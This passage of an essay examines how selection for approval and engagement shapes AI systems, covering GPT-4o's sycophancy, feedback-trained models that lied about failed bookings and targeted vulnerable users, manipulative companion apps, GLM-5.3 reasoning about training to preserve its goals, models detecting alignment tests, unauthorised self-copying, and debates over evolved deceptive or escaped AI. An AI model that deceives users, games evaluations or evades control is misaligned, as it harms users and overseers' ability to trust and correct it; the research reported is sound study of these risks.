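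Schoen, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval and are not secretly working towards a lasting goal. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he also warns that a model with a long-term goal could behave exactly like one that was only trying to beat a test.

Some models now reason about their training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe cases in which Z.ai's model considered, unprompted, that training might reinforce its current behaviour and make later models more likely to repeat it. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them by behaving well during training. The researchers' best guess is that the habit developed from the model's reasoning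 about graders and rewards during training. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* notes that models sometimes describe their successors as future versions of themselves.

Wheat didn't choose which plants were grown or foresee the results of selection. But an AI model supplies some of the foresight itself if it anticipates how training will change its successors and acts on that expectation. GLM-5.3's written reasoning doesn't prove that such an expectation affects what it does. Researchers could test this by giving two copies opposite beliefs about whether developers will train on their answers, then comparing their behaviour.

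## What selecting for approval and return visits has done to AI products

Social media companies selected for people's reactions long before most people had used a chatbot. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of reaction, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or stay on it for two minutes. The tweets that draw reactions may not be the ones people would choose to see.

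### Feeds that rank by reactions

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed for 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then went through all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

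Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24). They also left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (by 0.06), but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). In Twitter's own experiments, the ranked feed had kept people on the platform longer, so time spent there was a poor measure of whether they wanted the political tweets they saw.

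One of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms also test whether a feed brings users back, and pleasant feelings should help with that. The ranked tweets did make users happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A plausible explanation of what selection must favour can therefore be wrong even when we know what is doing the selecting.

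Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they wanted most. It contained less anger and less partisanship, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side was about as common as before. What people say they want is therefore a proxy with its own faults. However, the feed drew on only about 20 tweets per user, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. It is also uncertain whether ranking has a lasting effect on people's attitudes. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on hostility between political camps within three months.

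Northwestern University (2026) describes a newer experiment that compared three feeds over two months and about 20 million posts. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third ranked toxic posts and posts from the most prolific users lower, and favoured constructive discussion. This third feed cut people's exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform, which suggests that people don't need hostility to enjoy a feed.

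### How a flattering model passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised everything. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), saying that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

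Harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the plain answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises their weight to 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training begins to strengthen flattery.

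OpenAI then tested the update. It generally scored well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. None of the company's pre-launch tests checked for flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good results with users. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that the release was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

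*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and used intelligence and safety scores to narrow them to a handful. A version that staff called HH did best in live tests, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, but the company gave more weight to the test results.

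The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, also flattered users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, so flattery stayed in the product as a correlated trait.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases like these can't show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot, or with a less flattering one.

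### The five questions applied to GPT-4o

Selection happened in two cycles. In training, the model's answers varied, and the reward signals determined which kinds became more common. In the live test, staff chose between candidate versions that differed, and their choice became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

Users took part in both cycles by rating answers and coming back, but probably few of them realised they were shaping the chatbot for everyone else. OpenAI's staff had far more foresight. They decided how much the ratings counted and whether to listen to the testers. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and the company's own guidelines discouraged flattery. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

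If users' ratings had not made the model more flattering, the same update without the ratings signal would have made it just as flattering. OpenAI could run that comparison, but neither of its accounts reports one. It did investigate what went into HH and concluded that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This admission is fairly good evidence for the claim, since the company could have blamed other changes.

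The evidence that flattery brought people back is weaker. HH differed from its rivals in several ways, so people may have returned for its memory or its better answers.

### Training a model on simulated ratings

Researchers can isolate the effect of ratings by using simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that had already received safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

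In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it a thumbs-up for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging the harmful behaviour.

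The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from hints in their profiles and gave them harmful advice, while treating everyone else properly.

If each user gives 1 for the kind of reply they like and 0 for the other kind, a model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the replies it likes averages 1.00. The extra 0.02 is tiny, but the reward includes no penalty for pursuing it. The harm is also hard to find, because only about 20 conversations in a random sample of 1,000 would involve susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

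Attempts to prevent the behaviour sometimes redirected it. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and began talking people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

Williams and colleagues created the susceptible users, so their experiment can't show how many real people rate chatbots this way. It does show that a small minority may be enough, and that a good average score is weak evidence that a model treats that minority well.

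### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news, with instructions to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people compared two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the one most of them preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

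In their summary, El and Zou link a 6.3 per cent gain in sales to 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. They also link a 4.9 per cent gain in votes to 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement to 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. Some of these pairs combine results from different models or methods. For example, the gain in votes is from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric paired with it are from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points. The table lists each model with its own results, all from the second method.

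| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims | Messages with another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% | not measured |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% | not measured |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% | populism, 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% | populism, 23.0% to 25.0% |
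| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% | encouraging harm, 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% | encouraging harm, 1.0% to 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of these ten comparisons, but most of the changes were small. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competing for attention doesn't always make a model less truthful.

Falsehoods also can't explain most of the gains. Qwen's share of false posts rose by about 3 percentage points. Even if all of those extra posts had won their contests, instead of half, Qwen's winning share would have risen by only about 1.6 points, and it rose by 7.5. The audience may have preferred a livelier style that happened to include more made-up claims. In Sober's terms, that would be selection *of* false claims more than selection *for* them.

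The audiences were simulated, but El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), almost exactly the same rate as the simulated buyers.

### What flattery does to the people who receive it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a harm that falls partly on people outside the conversation. Across 11 models, AI approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

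The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right than those who got a more critical one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They were also more inclined to use the chatbot again. Only the user rates the answer, not the other person in the quarrel, who may have missed out on an apology.

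In a longer experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. Their satisfaction with their social lives was slightly lower than the neutral group's, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but they spent no less time with other people.

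In a separate test, 500 people talked to all three kinds of chatbot without being told which was which. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice.

### Apps that delay the goodbye

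Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many people say goodbye before leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how the apps respond. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and collected 1,200 replies to the goodbyes from six popular apps. In 37 per cent of the replies, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by appealing to guilt or hinting at something they had yet to hear.

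In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A company that only counts messages would still count an angry reply as engagement.

The same tactics made people more likely to say that they would quit the app and speak badly of it. The direction of selection may therefore depend on how long a company waits before it measures the result. Suppose that pressing users to stay when they say goodbye makes each user spend 10 per cent more time in an app but raises the share who quit each month from 5 to 7 per cent. Total monthly use would be higher at first but lower after five months, so the tactic would do better in a two-week test and worse in a year-long one.

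De Freitas and colleagues show that these replies are common and that they work, but not how they got into the apps. A company may have written them into a chatbot's instructions, or the model may have learned them in training. Only the company's records of what it tested and kept could show whether selection was responsible.

### What pushes the other way

A company that sells a flattering chatbot still has to satisfy people who need correct answers. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to ask for AI advice when a problem had a right answer than when it was a matter of taste, and when it was complex rather than simple. The pressure to be correct is weaker where nobody checks the answer, as when a chatbot wrongly supports someone in a quarrel.

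Bad publicity can change a product faster than sales can. OpenAI withdrew HH within days of its release, although HH had won the live test. By November 2025 the company also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which give it a reason to care about rare harms that barely affect average ratings.

Laboratories can also retrain their models. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems. But some users found it cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. When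 OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose it daily, according to Fortune (2026), though some of them protested.

These pressures do not fully cancel out, because the lawsuits and the psychiatrists' tests concern the worst conversations, while the target for daily users concerns all of them. A company can therefore reduce the worst conversations and gain daily users while still flattering most people a little.

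### Is selection by consumers benign?

The economist Tyler Cowen worries more about harmful people using AI than about what consumers select for. In a Marginal Revolution post of March 2026, he contrasts the market for AI with the choice of a mate. Some women may prefer "cads", men who sleep around. If their sons do the same and have many children, the preference can spread even though cads are bad for the women who choose them. Cowen sees nothing comparable in AI models, which spread by pleasing customers.

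Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence for his view. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, the conversations brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made answers more accurate where there was a right one. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

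When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, most of the benefit disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chatbot. This is probably because even a flattering adviser mentions things that people hadn't considered.

The same study found no sign of a race towards more flattery. The researchers sent their opening questions to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them flattered, but the level had not risen significantly since 2024. Participants also rated the extra-flattering chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

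*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) reached a similar result about demand, but showed more clearly the harm done by the ordinary level of flattery. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with different standing instructions. One test measured how often the model agreed with opinions that users stated. In another, a user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions.

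| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accuracy after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None (the default) | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Flatter strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Almost 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly flattering one, to discuss politics or improve an email. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and satisfying than the others. The flattering versions scored no better than the default. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions, so people lost little in that task by using a flattering version.

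Approval therefore seems to rise with flattery up to about the level that models already have, and then level off or fall. This also explains why most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose flattery when the alternative was a neutral chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not want more flattery than an ordinary chatbot already gave them. Conlon and Schwardmann note that this pattern would fit if companies had already tuned their models to users' taste. But models could also have learned to be agreeable from the text they were trained on.

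Cowen is right that consumers don't select for unlimited flattery, and for many everyday decisions the result looks benign. But customer satisfaction is weaker evidence of a good product than his argument needs. Under pressure, GPT-5.4-mini's default version was 22 percentage points less accurate than the accuracy-first version, yet people liked it more. Averages are also poor evidence of the effects on the small minority most at risk, or on the other party to a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves expect that flattery may do more harm where people's identity or pride is at stake.

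A taste for flattery could also spread much as the preference for cads does, even if it made people worse off. If flattering chatbots gave people a greater taste for flattery, those people would reward more flattering models. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood by the flattering chatbot as the weeks went on, which would be a first step, but nobody has shown the remaining steps.

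### Does the chatbot want you to come back?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of the ChatGPT of early 2025 that "the chatbot wanted to chat." This is a fair description of how OpenAI selected versions of ChatGPT. Staff tracked how many users returned each day, and the version called HH did well in the live test partly because more users came back. OpenAI had a financial reason to care about return visits, although its spokesperson said the company looks at them because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

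The phrase is less accurate as a description of training. The signal OpenAI added to the update rewarded answers that users rated highly, and a user can give an answer a thumbs-up and never come back, so "It was trained to please you" fits the evidence better.

None of this shows that the model had a motive. Williams and colleagues read the private reasoning of a model they had trained on ratings, and it sometimes described manipulating users, usually for the users' own good. But written reasoning is uncertain evidence of a motive, and the researchers had deliberately rewarded harmful replies in this experiment.

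For any other chatbot, the claim depends on what its company measures when deciding which versions to keep. It is probably true of a companion app whose owner tests different goodbye messages and keeps the one that makes people stay longest. It would be false of a coding assistant whose maker chooses between versions only by whether the code they write runs, even if programmers use it every morning.

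## Whether AI systems are bred by people or evolve on their own

The maker of a coding assistant or a companion app decides which versions to keep, much as a breeder decides which dogs will have puppies. Some researchers think that people are losing control of these decisions because of competition, and that AI systems will evolve in directions nobody chose. Others reply that AI systems are at least as domesticated as pet dogs.

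The novelist Samuel Butler raised this worry in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

### Hendrycks's argument

The modern form of this worry comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. In his lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), Hendrycks reduced the argument to three steps: natural selection produces selfish behaviour; it may become a dominant force in AI development; and future AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish, and people will lose control of them.

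"Selfish" here is closer to its everyday meaning than to Dawkins's technical one. It describes a system that protects itself and gathers power or resources regardless of what people want.

The second step relies on Lewontin's conditions. Many AI systems exist, they differ, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Competition between developers creates the selection pressure. Suppose one company checks every decision its AI makes, while a rival lets its AI act alone. If the rival is faster and cheaper, the careful company has to follow or lose its customers. Boudry and Friederich quote Hendrycks as expecting the agents that win such contests to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. Animals mostly help their relatives or those who return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that advanced AI systems would have either reason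 to help people.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or refused to breed from them, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody is selecting for other traits. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of "natural selection" to show that AI is subject to it, but a narrow one, selection without a chooser, to predict the results.

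They also draw on Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as Darwinian to varying degrees in several respects. AI development differs from a textbook case of Darwinian evolution in most of these respects.

| | Bacteria in a flask | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Mostly copying errors | Engineers, and AI systems that help them |
| How big the changes are | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
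| What a variant inherits from | Mainly its parent cell | Earlier models, and rivals' methods |
| What decides success | How fast each type divides | People's tests, purchases and decisions |

The argument for calling AI domesticated depends most on what decides which systems succeed. On this view, people control AI's reproduction because they decide which systems to build, release and discard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

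Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness. Competition, meanwhile, can reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they distrust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, for example, exposed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

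That example works because passengers, airlines and regulators all hear about a crash and want to prevent the next one. When a chatbot wrongly takes someone's side in a quarrel, the customer is pleased and nobody investigates. Competition rewards safety where the people choosing can see the danger and have reason to care. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works, but they see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness.

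But selection can make a system harmful without making it selfish. Ramsey and Tao (2026) make this point in their title, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. In the token market that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, agents became nearly useless at arithmetic without any tendency to protect themselves or seek power. Much of the danger therefore remains even if breeding won't make AI selfish.

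### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In breeder scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls.

Small ecosystems of self-copying programs have existed for decades. In Tierra, a simulated world, simple programs of this kind compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody rewarded either. The programs stay inside the simulation, so they can't compete for anything outside it.

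Müller and colleagues think that some current methods are becoming more like an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. As the agents get better at programming, they also get better at rewriting themselves. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents produce successors, so he counts this as breeding.

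According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the two sides agree that debates about AI risk need more evolutionary thinking and focus too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence. A virus, for example, can do great harm without being intelligent.

AI systems have already copied themselves without permission in tests. But a population of escaped models would evolve only if the copies also had heritable differences that affected how well they spread. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without evolving because their copies don't differ.

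A breeder may also have only partial control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say it will be hard to apply until somebody can measure it. They want a repeatable way to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

### Many users, many breeders

Models that anyone can download and modify are hard to classify as either bred by people or evolving on their own. Müller and colleagues argue that these models are easy to copy, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may train its model to be docile, but a platform may then select for engagement and criminals for skill at attack.

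Boudry answers that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds this way, and their varied tastes led to very different dogs. He thinks the same variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all turn selfish.

But varied tastes cancel out only where they differ. Suppose half of a model's users prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, but all of them are slightly more likely to keep a version that tells them a job is finished, because few of them check. The preferences about length cancel out. But if the reassuring version leaves 5 per cent more copies than the others in each round, it goes from 1 per cent of all copies to half in about 94 rounds, even though nobody wanted a model that reports unfinished work as done.

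Early farmers spread tough-eared wheat in much the same way, so Boudry's comparison with traditional breeding counts partly against him. A user acts as a breeder for the traits she notices and cares about, and as part of the environment for the rest.

### Ability and control

Müller and colleagues' main objection to the comparison with livestock is that people select AI systems for different traits. A farmer can select cows for their milk without making them better at escaping, but AI developers select for cognitive ability. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, this will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

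Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have selected them for strength for decades, and the ones that no grandmaster can beat are no harder to control than the old ones. In his view, a desire for self-preservation has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of selection in which nobody chooses what survives.

Chess programs have become far more able without becoming defiant, but they can't write code, study their own tests or persuade an engineer. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used the kind of general skills that companies select for, and could have done so without any wish to survive. Selecting for general ability therefore makes it easier for a system to get round its controls, but whether the system becomes more likely to try depends on what else people reward.

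Boudry cites a claim that newer models score better on alignment tests, as we would expect if companies were breeding them for good behaviour. But some models detect such tests, so the higher scores may partly reflect models getting better at passing them.

### Rare failures

Müller and colleagues argue in their July 2026 reply to Boudry that people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry grants that this carries some risk, but points out that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

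Testing can miss rare but disastrous failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no such failure. If the released model then holds ten million conversations a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

A dog breeder can't be sure of a puppy's temper either, but a vicious dog can bite only the people near it, while a company may run many copies of a model with the same flaw. Breeding has also produced potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, as Boudry and Friederich point out. The long history of breeding is therefore less reassuring than Boudry suggests.

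Boudry and Friederich have another reply to fears about hidden faults. A system that behaves well in order to survive selection must already want to survive, so they think explaining its selfishness by selection is nearly circular. This is a fair objection to stories that don't explain where a scheming machine's motives come from. But training could produce such a motive without generations of selection, and a fault that nobody notices can survive without any motive.

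### If some systems escaped

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably reproduce without supervision one day, either by accident or because somebody releases them. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that such systems would be hard to remove. Any incomplete attempt would leave behind the systems best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

They disagree about what would happen next. Szathmáry and his colleagues warn that people and AI systems share resources, so AI systems that copy themselves efficiently would sooner or later divert some that people need to live. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI systems would help to find and stop the others. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

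Boudry acknowledges one exception: prehistoric people, who were far cleverer than their prey, drove many large animals to extinction. He replies that escaped AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones, so people wouldn't face them alone. His answer depends on the domesticated systems being at least roughly as capable as the escaped ones and staying on people's side.

### Would selection favour deception?

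Some researchers have turned parts of this dispute into mathematical models, where they have to specify exactly what people copy and why.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) imagines AI systems that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power to give each system's descendants. That amount is the system's fitness. No design occurs twice in the family tree, so the tree only branches outwards.

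In this model, a fitter system can end up with fewer descendants in the long run. Suppose design A leaves three descendants, but every later system in its line leaves only one. Design B leaves two, and so does every later system in its line. After five generations, A's line has three members and B's has 32. Average fitness can also fall if systems keep designing worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself.

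He then supposes that a system's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from its real capability and one from its skill at deceiving the people who judge it. Under the same conditions, selection pushes both to their maximum. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 2, a fully capable honest system has a fitness of 10 and an equally capable deceptive one has 12. If the two lines started with equal numbers, the deceptive line would outnumber the honest one by about six to one after ten generations.

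This result assumes that deception doesn't make a model less capable and that people never change how they judge. Boudry says AI companies respond to deception by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. But retraining may not remove deception that the companies don't notice.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats each model as a bundle of beliefs. Every belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world, and models with higher scores are more likely to be copied. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive.

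When test scores carried no information about harm, the share of beliefs that were deceptive rose from about a quarter to about 35 per cent. The test removed low-scoring beliefs, both harmless and harmful, so harmful beliefs that scored well made up a larger share of those left. When scores matched true value perfectly, there were no deceptive beliefs.

Another version began with a group of high-scoring harmful beliefs that made up 10 per cent of the total. By the end, about 32 per cent of beliefs were deceptive. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second also includes beliefs from other groups that happened to score well and do harm. Deception fell significantly without lowering test scores only when Eicher combined evaluators that improved, tests that changed and a supply of new beliefs.

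*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI agents that create variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation measures the wrong thing, trying more variants only leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving.

### When helping people pays

Butler also suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us to exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows why this dependence may not be enough to ensure kind treatment.

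In the model, a lineage is many AI copies that share the same weights and equipment. A copy can use all its resources to make more copies, or use a fraction *c* of them to help people. In each generation, a failure hits the whole lineage at once with probability *p*. After a failure, people restore some of the copies.

If people restore all copies alike, selection favours no helping at all. Helpful copies may make people richer and better able to run AI, but rival lineages share this benefit without paying for it. Helping spreads only if people favour the copies that helped. Let *s* be the probability that they restore a helpful copy and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. If *s* is more than one half and people offer no other reward, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

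*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

where *a* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. If the result is below zero, no copies help, and if it is above one, they all do.

Suppose that failures hit in 2 per cent of generations and that helping costs 5 per cent of a copy's resources.

| Probability that people restore a helpful copy (*s*) | Self-repair relative to people's help (*a*) | Share of helpful copies |
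|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 80% | 0 | 7% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0% |

Helping people protects a lineage from dying out, because people restore copies that help them. If people never restored unhelpful copies and the lineage couldn't repair itself, a lineage that never helped would grow fastest until its first failure and then die out. A lineage in which some copies helped would grow a little more slowly but survive. Helping gives less protection if people often restore unhelpful copies by mistake, or if the lineage can recover without people. Selection for kindness in Butler's machines would therefore weaken as they became more independent.

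The mixture depends on the assumption that copies in the same lineage choose independently, but copies of one model often behave alike. If they all made the same choice each time, selection would generally favour always helping or never helping. Nobody knows the values of *p*, *c* and *a* for real AI companies either, so the formula is more useful for showing whether a change in these values would make helping more or less common than for calculating how common it would be.

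People may also stop favouring the helpful copies, because checking which ones helped takes effort and those who leave the checking to others enjoy the same benefits. If people judge imperfectly, heavy penalties can favour systems that merely look helpful or that evade control. Even where some helping survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from declining.

Under the model's assumptions, AI lineages that can't restore themselves weaken as the human population shrinks, so they can't drive people to extinction.

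### Chatbot personas that spread

The closest real case of something spreading in ways developers didn't plan may involve pieces of text rather than copied models. In September 2025, Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong. She had searched hundreds of accounts, mainly on Reddit, for people who said their chatbot had "awakened" as a new personality.

The personalities were strikingly alike. Many shared a fascination with spirals, so Lopez called them spiral personas. The reports began suddenly in April 2025, mainly from users of GPT-4o. Many of these users later posted texts that their chatbots had helped write. Some were prompts, which people called seeds, that others could paste into a chatbot to bring out a similar persona. Others seemed meant for future models to absorb in training. Lopez thought most of the relationships were parasitic, but found some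 that seemed harmless or even good for the user.

Lopez went looking for cases, so her collection can't show how common they are. She could read what people posted but not most of their conversations, and anyone who tried a seed without success had little reason to post about it.

The posts also can't show that the texts made the personas alike. Sperber's objection to memes applies here. GPT-4o may have drifted towards the same persona with anyone who talked to it about consciousness for long enough, just as the players in his game would all draw the same star. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to one another in 2025, the copies often drifted into spiritual language without any seed. The sudden start in April could also have come from a change to ChatGPT that reached everyone at once, though a text that had been spreading unnoticed might have seemed to appear just as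 suddenly.

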